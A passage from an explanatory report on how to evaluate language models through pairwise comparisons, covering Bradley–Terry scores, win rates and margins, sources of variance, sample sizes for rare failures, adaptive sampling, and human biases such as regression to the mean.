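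These contradictions largely canceled out over the whole test. When the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results over all the instructions, they found no full cycle among 20 models. Milder inconsistencies remained, and the ranking still depended on which model served as the common opponent. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

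A group of consistent judges can also produce a cycle if its members want different things. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This voting paradox could easily arise in a public vote where some people care most about accuracy and others about brevity or tone.

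Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single language model can behave like such a group. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. The choices were too inconsistent to come from one ordering with equal random noise added to every item, and a mixture of several orderings often predicted them better. Failing their statistical test doesn't by itself establish multiple orderings, because one ordering with unequal noise can fail it too. But normally distributed noise can't explain a full cycle, even if the amounts are unequal, and they found some cycles. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

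An evaluator who finds a cycle can look for its cause by showing each judge the same three answers in every pairing and in both orders. If one judge's verdicts still form a cycle, that judge is inconsistent. If each judge is consistent but the majority verdicts form a cycle, the judges disagree about what matters. If neither happens, the likely cause is variation in the models' answers. Judging by Xu and colleagues' 20 models, full cycles in a large ranking are probably rare. Reversals are the greater practical concern because they need only two models and leave no visible contradiction.

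### Random text in one output out of twenty

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested how rare but severe failures affect different kinds of score. They used the outputs of six systems that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone. They made a damaged copy of each system's outputs by adding long random strings to a random 5% of them, then ranked all 12 versions together.

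One measure was edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn an output into a reference text. Another was Bradley–Terry strength, fitted to pairwise comparisons in which the output closer to the reference won.

| | Average edit distance (lower is better) | Bradley–Terry strength |
|---|---|---|
| MICE | 230 | 0.093 |
| MICE, damaged | 384 | 0.077 |
| Llama 2 | 274 | 0.095 |
| Llama 2, damaged | 438 | 0.078 |

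On edit distance, the damage moved MICE from second place to eighth, behind all six undamaged systems. In the pairwise Bradley–Terry ranking, the original was fourth and the damaged copy was sixth. The damaged copy of Crowd, the best system, came second in that ranking, ahead of five systems with no random text.

An automatic measure decided these comparisons, and no human judge saw the damaged outputs. People would probably want to penalize a page of random characters more than a text-overlap measure does, but they could only vote for the other output, so the damage could still lower a system's win rate by at most five percentage points. The same arithmetic limits the effect of every kind of failure. If two models are identical except that one does something disastrous in 1% of its answers, that model wins 49.5% of their comparisons and trails by 3.5 Elo points.

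Averages can hide failures in the same way if the scores have a limited range. Levtsov and Ustalov's ranking by chrF, which measures overlapping sequences of characters on a scale from 0 to 100, also remained largely stable. Average edit distance changed sharply because edit distance has no upper limit, so a single output with enough random text can dominate the average.

Whether stability is a fault depends on the failure. Levtsov and Ustalov see it partly as an advantage of pairwise comparison, which can identify a promising system that makes rare but serious errors. If the random text came from an easily fixed formatting bug, the pairwise ranking would give a better idea of what the system could do. Someone about to deploy the system as it stands would want to know about the bug. Levtsov and Ustalov advise filtering out extreme cases or using several measures.

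### The case for relying on win rates

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) offer a mathematical defense of the win rate in *Preference learning made easy*, a paper about training models on preference data, which records which of two answers people preferred. They asked what kinds of score can evaluate a model from such data alone, and set two requirements.

The first requirement is that the score should follow preferences. If there is only one prompt and each model always gives the same answer to it, a model must score higher when people are more likely to prefer its answer. The second requirement is that the score should weight each kind of answer by how often the model gives it. If a model gives one kind of answer 30% of the time and another kind 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of the score for the first kind plus 70% of the score for the second. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts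 and of opponents.

Zhang and Ranganath proved that only one family of scores meets both requirements. To calculate a score in this family, an evaluator applies an increasing function h to the probability that people prefer the model's answer in each pairing, then averages the results over prompts and answers. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

The proof shows that preference data alone can't measure margins, which may still matter to users. Measuring them takes extra information or an extra assumption, and the function h provides one way to make such an assumption. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds for individual answers, so that people's preferences become more lopsided as the gap in quality grows. If h converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the score equals the difference in average quality, up to a choice of units.

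This can reverse the ranking of the steady and erratic models. The example has so far assumed that judges always recognize the better answer. Suppose instead that only 60% of them prefer an answer scored 70 to one scored 65. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that 99.5% prefer a 65 to a 0. The erratic model's ordinary win rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or about 54%, which puts it 28 Elo points ahead. Averaging the log-odds gives −0.16, which puts it 28 points behind.

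The judges' uncertainty has cut the erratic model's lead from 382 points to 28, because narrow wins now count for less than clear ones. If only 55% of judges preferred the 70, the erratic model's win rate would be barely above 50%. Disagreement therefore gives some information about margins, but using it fully would be difficult. An evaluator would need many judges for the same two answers to distinguish a 99% preference from a 99.9% one, and the log-odds are infinite when the judges are unanimous.

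Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, provide an empirical defense of pairwise comparison. They took five tests with known correct answers, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning, and removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. They gave pairs of answers, without the key, to an automated judge, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which chose the answer it rated more likely to be correct. They then fitted Bradley–Terry scores for 10 to 27 models per test and compared the resulting rankings with rankings by accuracy.

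The reported rank correlations are above 0.9. On four of the tests, 6% to 9% of the pairs of models were in the wrong order. The weakest result was on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The judge could answer only 4.9% of these questions, and 20% of the pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 38% when the same judge graded each answer separately as right or wrong.

This is strong evidence that pairwise comparison can recover accuracy, even with a weak judge. It is also what the arithmetic predicts, because an answer that can only be right or wrong has no margins to lose. Suppose A is right with probability a and B is right with probability b. Each probability includes the cases where both are right, so those cases cancel out in the difference:

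P(only A is right) − P(only B is right) = a − b

If the judge always picks a right answer over a wrong one and treats all other pairs as ties, A's share of wins minus its share of losses equals the difference between the two models' accuracies. With ties counted as half a win, a model that is right 80% of the time therefore has a 55% win rate against one that is right 70% of the time, whether or not they fail on the same questions. A less accurate model cannot beat a more accurate one, so three models cannot form a cycle in which each beats the next. A judge who recognizes the right answer only 60% of the time would shrink the difference between wins and losses to a fifth of its size but leave the order unchanged, as long as the judge was equally reliable for every pair of models.

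In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judge still had to choose one. The more accurate models tended to win these comparisons too, which could otherwise have distorted the ranking. They won partly because the less accurate models more often kept repeating themselves after giving their final answer, which made the judges less likely to choose them. The researchers also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which made the order somewhat easier to recover.

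Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusion to tasks with correct answers and leave open whether it holds for open-ended ones. It might not, because a third level of quality is enough to make a reversal possible. The example of the steady and erratic models uses only three scores, 0, 65 and 70. An essay or a piece of advice can be excellent, adequate, useless or harmful, and the distances between those levels are unlikely to be equal.

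Even on pass-or-fail tasks, a win rate that matches average accuracy does not measure consistency. In Li and colleagues' study of business tasks, GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than GPT-5.4 to pass a task on all 20 attempts. Yet a judge who compared one run of each model on every task and recognized every failure would have given GPT-5.4 a win rate of about 53.6%.

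## Choosing how many prompts, answers and judges to use

The 53.6% win rate calculated for GPT-5.4 over GPT-6 Astra would change somewhat with different tasks, new runs or another judge. The size of the change depends on how many prompts, answers and judges the evaluator uses.

### Three sources of variation

A verdict depends on the prompt, the answer each model happened to produce, and the judge. An evaluator can measure each effect by repeating the corresponding part of the comparison.

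| Source of variation | How to reveal it |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Compare the models' average results on different prompts |
| Answer | Draw new answers to the same prompt and show them to the same judge |
| Judge | Show the same two answers to other judges, and to the same judge again later |

The choice of prompts can change a result even when the answers barely vary. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 wordings of an instruction by how well small models performed with each. They used greedy decoding, so the models' answers were nearly fixed, but five random sets of 200 test questions still produced between three and five different top-ranked wordings.

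*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) compared how much a model's score varies when the model answers again and when judges regrade the same answers. The study collected three answers to each prompt and had a panel of three automated judges grade every answer three times. New answers caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading, so the paper recommends spending money on new answers before regrading.

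However, regrading with the same panel only shows how often the panel disagrees with itself. Rerunning one judge would have missed most of the disagreement between judges in *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector. Scores from one automated judge had a standard deviation of about 0.05 when it graded the same answer ten times, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 across three different judges.

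People are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how models should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, judges who pick their usual favorite 80% of the time would be expected to match their earlier choices at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

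Using experts as judges doesn't necessarily prevent disagreement. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated research plans written by two versions of an AI agent. On average, two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by more than the measured difference between the two versions.

### Five pairs of summaries for each article

In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) tested how much a judge's choice depends on which answers the judge happens to see. They hired 30 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each news article or chat conversation they read, judges compared five pairs of summaries. Each pair had a new summary from each of the same two models, in random order, and judges could declare no preference. The study covered four combinations of models and texts, with 50 texts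 per combination and three judges per text, giving 600 sets of five verdicts.

On the 100 news articles, judges picked the same model all five times in 46% of cases, compared with about 6% if they had flipped coins. Leaving ties aside, a model would have to win 86% of the pairs on every article to produce the 46% figure.

Some of the inconsistency probably came from the judges, but nobody saw the same pair twice, so we can't tell how much. If these judges were as inconsistent as those in the memory study, they would give the same verdict on all five showings of an unchanged pair only 33% to 40% of the time. Judges who make all five comparisons in one sitting are probably more consistent. An evaluator could measure their consistency by including one pair twice.

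Ghosh and colleagues also wanted to predict which texts would produce consistent verdicts. They proposed a measure called separability, which compares how similar each model's answers are to one another with how similar they are to the other model's answers:

separability = (higher of the two models' similarity within its own answers) − (similarity across the two models)

Suppose model A's five summaries of an article have an average similarity to one another of 0.9, model B's average 0.7, and the average similarity between the two models' summaries is 0.5. Separability is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the similarity between models were 0.8, separability would be only 0.1. By default, the researchers measured similarity with a length-adjusted version of BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context.

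Separability is low when all the summaries look alike. For example, the two models' summaries were almost interchangeable for a chat in which Ursula reports scoring 93 on a French exam. Separability is also low when each model's summaries vary so much that neither model's have a recognizable character.

Separability predicted the consistency of verdicts fairly well. When separability was 0.2 or less, most sets of five verdicts included votes for both models. At about 0.4, fewer than half did in each of the four combinations. Automated judges showed a similar pattern.

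But separability measures differences in text, which may have little to do with quality. Two summaries that differ only in one date are nearly identical by this measure, but a judge who knows the right date would consistently prefer one. Two equally good essays in different styles can be highly separable. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't show which answer is better.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found a related pattern among systems that write long research answers. Judges agreed with one another more when they compared the most distinct systems, but not when they compared only the best ones. Ranking leading models therefore probably involves some of the hardest comparisons.

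### The precision of a win rate

Suppose an evaluator uses n prompts and collects m pairs of answers for each, with a different judge for every pair. The variance of the estimated win rate is

variance = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / m) / n

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive this formula for answers that are right or wrong, but it applies equally to votes that are wins or losses. Between-prompt variance measures how much a model's chance of winning changes from one prompt to another. Within-prompt variance covers everything that can change the verdict on a single prompt, including which answers are drawn and who judges them.

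Suppose model A wins 55% of the time on average and the between-prompt variance is 0.04. The standard deviation is then 0.2, so on a particular prompt A's chance of winning is often as low as 35% or as high as 75%. The total variance of a single vote is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, so the within-prompt variance is 0.2475 − 0.04 = 0.2075. The square root of the formula gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true win rate.

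| Prompts | Pairs per prompt | Total votes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed win rate. If model A won 55% of 200 votes, the interval would run from 48% to 62%, so the evaluator couldn't be confident that A was better. With the same win rate and 1,000 votes, it would run from 52% to 58%.

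For a given number of votes, new prompts sharpen the average faster than repeated answers, unless A's chance of winning is the same on every prompt. Even unlimited pairs on the same 200 prompts would leave a standard error of 1.4 points. But a new prompt may cost more than another pair. A judge who has read a long article can compare a second pair of summaries without reading it again. If c is the extra cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of judging one pair, the most precise design for a fixed budget has

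m = √(c × within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance)

In the example, if a new prompt costs four times as much as a pair, the best number of pairs per prompt is about 4.6.

The formula treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population. If the evaluator cares only about these 200 prompts, perhaps because they are the standard requests a company's customers make, the variance between prompts no longer counts as error. Five pairs per prompt would then give a standard error of 1.4 points.

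It also assumes that the prompts are independent. Several questions about one passage, or several versions of one question, tend to produce similar results and contain less information than the same number of unrelated questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for this could make standard errors more than three times as large on popular tests.

### What repeated answers add

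An evaluator who collects only one pair of answers per prompt can't tell whether model A has a 55% chance of winning on every prompt, or always wins on 55% of the prompts and always loses on the rest. Collecting several pairs per prompt would quickly distinguish the two cases.

Repeated answers can also expose bad questions. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 answers per prompt from several models. They found 18 math questions on which one model gave similar answers each time but was almost always marked wrong. On inspection, 44% of these had an incorrect reference answer or could reasonably be read in more than one way.

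When the number of questions is fixed and a program can grade the answers, collecting several answers to each question may also be the cheapest way to gain precision. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that variation between repeated answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 8 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant if each gives one answer per problem. Averaging the scores of many answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Human judgments cost much more than automatic grading, so it will usually be better to have judges rate answers to new prompts than more answers to the same ones.

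### Why extra prompts can't replace judges

The standard errors above assume a different judge for every vote. In practice, one judge often casts dozens or hundreds of votes, and a judge who prefers shorter answers will keep favoring the model that writes them.

Suppose judges differ in how often they choose model A, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs from the 1,000 prompts, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 3.5 points, no better than 200 prompts with a different judge for each. Adding prompts with the same ten judges would not bring it below 3.2 points, because the votes would still reflect only ten people's tastes. If a hundred judges made ten comparisons each, the same number of votes would give a standard error of 1.8 points.

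*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this effect in automated judges. When judges scored answers from 0 to 5, they favored different systems, so on prompts from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, a single judge could not reach the usual standard of reliability however many prompts it scored. When judges instead chose between two answers, this kind of disagreement almost disappeared, and one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

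This supports pairwise comparison, but Anand's judges were language models, which may have more similar preferences than people do. Evaluators who use human judges should still check how much their judges' preferences differ.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, estimated how ignoring which ratings come from the same judge changes the number of ratings a statistical test needs to tell two models apart. They simulated the two models, one slightly worse than the other, by resampling existing human ratings. For social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, the estimate was 500 ratings when the analysis ignored who had rated what, and 1,000 to 2,500 when it kept each batch's judges together, depending on how the researchers scored the models. The exact figures may not apply to pairwise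 votes, because these were ratings of single comments. Evaluators can account for repeated judges only if they record an anonymous identifier for each judge, which many published datasets leave out.

### How many answers a rare failure requires

An evaluation can estimate a win rate fairly precisely and still miss a serious failure. If a model fails in 1% of its answers, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent answers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires 299 answers. If it fails in 0.1% of its answers, the same chance requires 2,995.

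If all n sampled answers are good, the model's failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 1.5% for 200 answers and about 6% for 50.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more answers than finding one failure. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 2%, an evaluator needs about 2,300 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

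The answers also have to cover enough prompts. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in 100 and never fails on the others. Collecting 30 answers to each of ten prompts gives only a 10% chance of seeing a failure, while collecting one answer to each of 299 prompts gives a 95% chance. This concern is realistic because GPT-6.2 Astra's errors clustered on a few prompts in Kelly and colleagues' test. However, evaluators need repeated answers to an especially important prompt to measure how often the model fails on it.

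These figures assume that the judge recognizes every failure. A judge who notices only half of them would need to read 598 answers instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1% of answers. Programs that search for known kinds of failure can check thousands of answers and pass the suspicious ones to people.

### Modeling unreliable judges

Some judges rush or guess, which pulls the win rate toward 50%. If a model should win 60% of the time but judges guess on half the comparisons, it will win only 55%. Because its lead has halved, the evaluator needs about four times as many votes to detect it.

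Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, add a reliability score to the Bradley–Terry model. Each judge is assumed to make a real judgment with probability q and to flip a coin otherwise:

P(judge picks A) = q × P(A beats B) + (1 − q) × ½

Because q isn't known in advance, the software starts with rough estimates of every model's strength and every judge's q, then calculates how likely each vote is to be a real judgment. If A is estimated to win 80% of real judgments against B and a judge has a q of 0.5, a vote for A has a 62% chance of being a real judgment, and a vote for B has a 29% chance. The software weights each vote by this chance, updates its estimates of the models and judges, and repeats until the estimates settle.

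The researchers tested this mainly on comparisons of compressed images. With judges who had not passed a screening for eyesight and display quality, their method identified the best system in 61% of repeated samples, compared with 24% for a Bradley–Terry model that weighted all judges equally. With screened judges, both methods identified it at least about 99% of the time. Their method barely improved the full ranking in either case. Two of the researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the data.

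The method needs several votes from each judge, so it would help little on a site where most visitors vote once or twice. It also can't easily tell a careless judge from a careful one with unusual preferences. If most judges like long answers, someone who consistently prefers short ones will look unreliable, and the software will give that person's votes less weight. An evaluator can check by giving judges a few pairs in which one answer is clearly wrong, or by repeating pairs. A careful judge with unusual preferences should still reject the wrong answers and vote consistently on repeated pairs.

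### Choosing comparisons as the results come in

A fixed plan wastes votes on questions the evaluator has already answered. If one model has won 30 of its first 32 comparisons with another, a hundred more will probably not change the conclusion about which is better.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, decide when to stop comparing two models, A and B, by treating each vote as a bet. The evaluator opens two imaginary accounts with $1 each, one for bets on A and the other for bets on B. An evaluator who expects A to win 60% of the time multiplies the first account by 1.2 after a vote for A and by 0.8 after a vote for B. The comparison ends when either account reaches $20. The account for bets on the worse model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, even though the evaluator checks after every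 vote.

This rule needs fewer votes when one model is clearly better. If the bets match the model's win rate, the balance reaches $20 after roughly 23 votes for a model that wins 75% of the time, 150 votes for one that wins 60%, and 600 for one that wins 55%. The researchers combined the rule with a sorting procedure that compares only the pairs of models it needs, and they allowed a higher risk of error on pairs that needed many votes to settle.

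In tests that replayed three collections of existing comparisons, the method used 7% to 22% of the available votes. It ranked 46 models on data from Arena, and its ranking agreed with 61.0% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry ranking based on all the votes agreed with 62.6%, and a random order would agree with 50%.

Choosing informative prompts contributed much less. Using a language model to predict which prompts would produce clear preferences needed fewer votes than random selection in only 57% to 59% of trials. Choosing prompts on which the two models' answers shared the fewest words was worse than random selection, needing fewer votes in 41% to 44% of trials. Word overlap is a cruder measure than separability because it ignores how much each model's own answers vary, but the result suggests that visible differences between answers are a poor guide to which prompts make votes most useful.

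*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers collected so far to choose which prompts to repeat. Suppose the evaluator wants to count the prompts on which a model succeeds more than half the time. After ten successes in ten tries, another answer to the same prompt adds almost no information. After six in ten, there is still roughly a one-in-four chance that the true success rate is below half, so another answer is worth collecting. On two sets of agent tasks, this approach needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than repeating every prompt equally. On a pairwise comparison of two models using MT-Bench prompts, it needed less than half as many. It made almost no difference on a test of harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all of them and few prompts were uncertain.

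### How choosing prompts can change the result

Suppose half of users' prompts ask for code, where model A wins 80% of the time, and half ask for advice, where it wins 40%. Its overall win rate is 60%. If an evaluator decides that advice prompts are more informative and uses them for three-quarters of the comparisons, A's win rate falls to 50%. That is the win rate for a group of users who ask for advice more often than the actual users do.

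Weighting the votes can correct this. Each vote is weighted by how common its type of prompt is among users, divided by how often the evaluator chose that type. Code prompts make up half of real use but a quarter of the sample, so each vote on them counts twice. Advice prompts make up the other half of real use but three-quarters of the sample, so each vote on them counts as two-thirds of a vote. The weighted win rate is 0.25 × 2 × 80% + 0.75 × ⅔ × 40% = 60%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues build these weights into their bets, so a poor guess about which prompts are informative means they need more votes but doesn't raise the limit on the risk of choosing the wrong model.

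The correction works only if the evaluator records the selection probabilities and gives every kind of prompt some chance of selection. Weighting cannot make up for a kind of prompt that the evaluator never uses. Ghosh and colleagues warn that removing low-separability prompts could therefore bias an evaluation. If two models summarize most news articles equally well, leaving those articles out would make the models seem more different than users would find them.

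Choosing difficult prompts may also save less money than expected. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) found that the texts models translated worst also tended to take people longer to judge. A selection method that halves the number of prompts therefore doesn't necessarily halve the cost, and the researchers recommend estimating judging time before choosing prompts.

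## What judges infer from a few answers

The designs in the last section let an evaluator calculate how much a set of verdicts can establish, but a judge who reads one or two answers forms an opinion of the model without that calculation. Research on other kinds of prediction suggests that this opinion will match those few answers too closely. Most of that research concerns students, flight instructors and economic forecasters, so applying it to AI answers is an inference except where a study used AI.

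### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model's answers average 60 on a 100-point scale, and their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. After an answer that scores 80, the next one has a 91% chance of scoring lower, and after a 40 it has the same chance of scoring higher. The model hasn't changed, but an 80 took some luck, which doesn't carry over to the next answer. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of less extreme results to follow extreme ones when results depend partly on chance.

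People often invent a cause for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme performances to be followed by more ordinary ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, give an example from pilot training. Instructors usually praise trainees after a very good maneuver and criticize them after a very bad one. The next attempt is likely to be worse in the first case and better in the second, even if the instructor says nothing. Instructors therefore come to believe that criticism works and praise does harm.

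Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave graduate students in psychology a version of this problem. Instructors at a flight school had followed psychologists' advice to praise every good maneuver, then complained that praise made the next attempt worse. The students had to say how the psychologists should reply. Some suggested that praise made pilots overconfident, and others doubted the instructors' impressions. None mentioned regression to the mean, although all had studied it.

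AI users can easily make the instructors' mistake. Someone who gets a poor answer, adds "think carefully this time" and tries again in a new chat will probably get a better answer and may credit the added words. In the example above, resending the original prompt would have improved on the 40 nine times in ten. To find out whether the words help, the user would have to compare several answers given with the added words to several given without them. Conversely, if a new model's first answer is brilliant, its later answers will probably be less impressive, and the user may conclude that the company has made the model worse.

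### Predictions as extreme as the evidence

Kahneman and Tversky found that people don't allow for regression to the mean when they predict from weak evidence, so their predictions are too extreme. In one experiment, 38 people read five-adjective descriptions of new college students and judged how each student's apparent ability compared with the rest of the class. Another 36 people read the same descriptions and predicted how the students would rank by grades at the end of the year. Five adjectives are weak evidence about a year's grades, so the predictions should have stayed much closer to the middle of the class than the judgments did. They were almost as spread out, with an average standard deviation of 24.0 percentile points, compared with 25.7 for the judgments.

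Kahneman and Tversky describe another study, in which people read about a single practice lesson by a student teacher. People's predictions of the teacher's competence five years later were as extreme as their ratings of the lesson. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to representativeness, the tendency to predict whatever outcome best resembles the evidence. A judge who reads an excellent answer and concludes that the model is excellent may be doing the same thing, treating a question about the model as a question about the answer.

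Experience didn't prevent this error. Officers on an Israeli army selection board rated candidates after several days of tests and then predicted their final grades in officer training. They knew that research had found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 between such predictions and the results. At a correlation of 0.3, candidates who seem two standard deviations better than average will finish, on average, only 0.6 standard deviations above it. The officers still predicted top grades as often as trainees earned them. The only clear difference between the distributions of predicted and actual grades was that the officers predicted too few failures.

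The graduate students also failed on a problem that explicitly described the role of chance. A randomly chosen person scores 140 on an IQ test, and the score is the sum of a true score and a random error. The students had to give an upper bound they were 95% sure was above the true score and a lower bound they were 95% sure was below it. Since 140 is far above average, the error was probably positive and the true score is probably lower. Of 108 students, 73 centered their range on 140, and 11 centered it above 140.

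Kahneman and Tversky note that people are most confident when they predict outstanding success, followed by complete failure, though these extreme predictions usually have the largest errors. People are also more confident when two pieces of evidence agree, even if one largely repeats the other. In one experiment, people predicted grades from two pairs of aptitude tests and were more confident with the pair whose scores usually agreed, although the other pair contained more information. An AI answer that is both fluent and neatly organized could give a judge the same unwarranted confidence, because most models can produce the two together whether or not the content is right.

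### Neglect of sample size

More answers justify more extreme conclusions, but people respond weakly to the amount of evidence. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Of the students, 53 thought the hospitals would be about the same, 21 chose the larger and 21 chose the smaller. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, which would have about 55 such days a year compared with about 25 at the larger one, because a small sample is more likely to be far from 50% boys.

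Another of their problems is close to what an evaluator faces. Two-thirds of the balls in an urn are one color and one-third are another. One person draws five balls and gets four red and one white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and eight white. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them, so only the difference between the counts matters. The odds are 8 to 1 after the first sample and 16 to 1 after the second. Yet most people think the first sample is much stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red, because 80% of it is red, compared with 60% of the second.

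The same arithmetic applies to two AI models if an evaluator knows that one of them beats the other two-thirds of the time, but not which one. Winning 12 of 20 comparisons is then stronger evidence that a model is the better of the two than winning four of five, although it looks less impressive.

People sometimes underreact, however. Tversky and Kahneman report that in problems like the urn, people's estimates of the odds are usually much less extreme than the correct odds. A judge may therefore give too much weight to a striking answer and too little to a long series of narrow wins.

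### How far to discount an impressive answer

The correction is to move each model's observed score toward the average of comparable models. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The size of the correction depends on how much the models' true averages differ, how much each model's answers vary, and the number of answers, k:

predicted lead = observed lead × between-model variance / (between-model variance + within-model variance / k)

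Suppose the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each model's answers have a standard deviation of 15 points around its own average. If a judge sees one answer that is 20 points above the average of all the models, the best prediction of that model's true average is 20 × 25 / (25 + 225) = 2 points above the average of all the models. If the judge sees nine answers that average 20 points above it, the prediction is 20 × 25 / (25 + 225/9) = 10 points above.

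| Answers averaged | Share of the lead to keep | Prediction after a 20-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 points |
| 4 | 31% | 6.2 points |
| 9 | 50% | 10 points |
| 25 | 74% | 14.7 points |
| 100 | 92% | 18.3 points |

With these figures, the quality of a single answer correlates at 0.32 with the model's average quality. That is within the range that the army officers knew about and ignored.

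The formula works for pairs too. If model A's answer is 20 points better than model B's, the predicted difference between the models is 2 points, and there is about a 62% chance that A is better on average. If A's lead averages 20 points over nine pairs, the predicted difference is 10 points and the chance is 98%. If a judge reports only that A won a single pair, without the margin, the chance that A is better rises from 50% to only about 60%, even if the judge is certain which answer was better.

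How much judges should discount a model's observed lead depends on the models and the task. Haase and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, while repeated runs and models' reactions to particular prompts accounted for 23%. If those shares held for a new comparison, someone who saw one answer from a model and knew the average for that prompt should expect the model's overall lead to be 41/(41 + 23), or 64%, of the lead they observed. The 12 models in that study differed widely. The leading models on a public ranking are much closer together, so judges should discount their leads more.

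The answers also have to be sampled independently from the kind of work the judge cares about. Nine answers to one prompt may all be good because the model handles that prompt well, and averaging them won't remove that advantage. The judge's errors count as part of the within-model variance, and a bias that affects all nine scores won't average out either.

People tend to neglect the overall average once they have a specific case to look at. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that a set of 100 descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Without a description, people correctly put the chance that a randomly chosen person was an engineer at 30% or 70%, depending on their group. After reading descriptions, the two groups gave average estimates of 50% and 55%. Even for a description with nothing relevant to either profession, the typical estimate was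 50% in both groups. A judge who knows that two models usually perform about equally well may likewise forget this while reading their answers.

### When an extreme answer reveals spread

The formula assumes that every model's answers have the same spread. If the spreads differ, a brilliant answer may mainly show that the model's answers vary widely. Suppose two models both average 60, one with a spread of 15 and the other with a spread of 5. The first scores above 75 on 16% of its answers and the second on 0.1%, so an answer that good is more than 100 times as likely to come from the first model.

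An excellent answer can even be evidence that the worse model wrote it. Suppose the consistent model averages 65 instead, and a judge sees one answer without knowing which of the two models wrote it.

| Score of the answer | Chance that the better model wrote it |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4% |
| 60 | 65% |
| 65 | 76% |
| 70 | 69% |
| 75 | 40% |
| 80 | 7% |

A good answer is the strongest evidence that a model is the better one, but an outstanding answer is strong evidence that it is the worse one. A judge who assumes that higher scores always mean a better model will therefore misinterpret outstanding answers.

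*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, and supports this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and professional economic forecasts published in the *Wall Street Journal*. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that because extreme events are rare, forecasters who weigh all the available information seldom predict them, while those who overreact to a weak signal predict them often and are sometimes right.

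The professional data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. In an interview that Marotta On Money republished as *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), Jerker Denrell said that the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts had the worst overall record "by far". Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives another example, Sung Won Sohn, who was one of the few to predict high inflation when most forecasters expected it to be low. He credited the prediction to a visit to a jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

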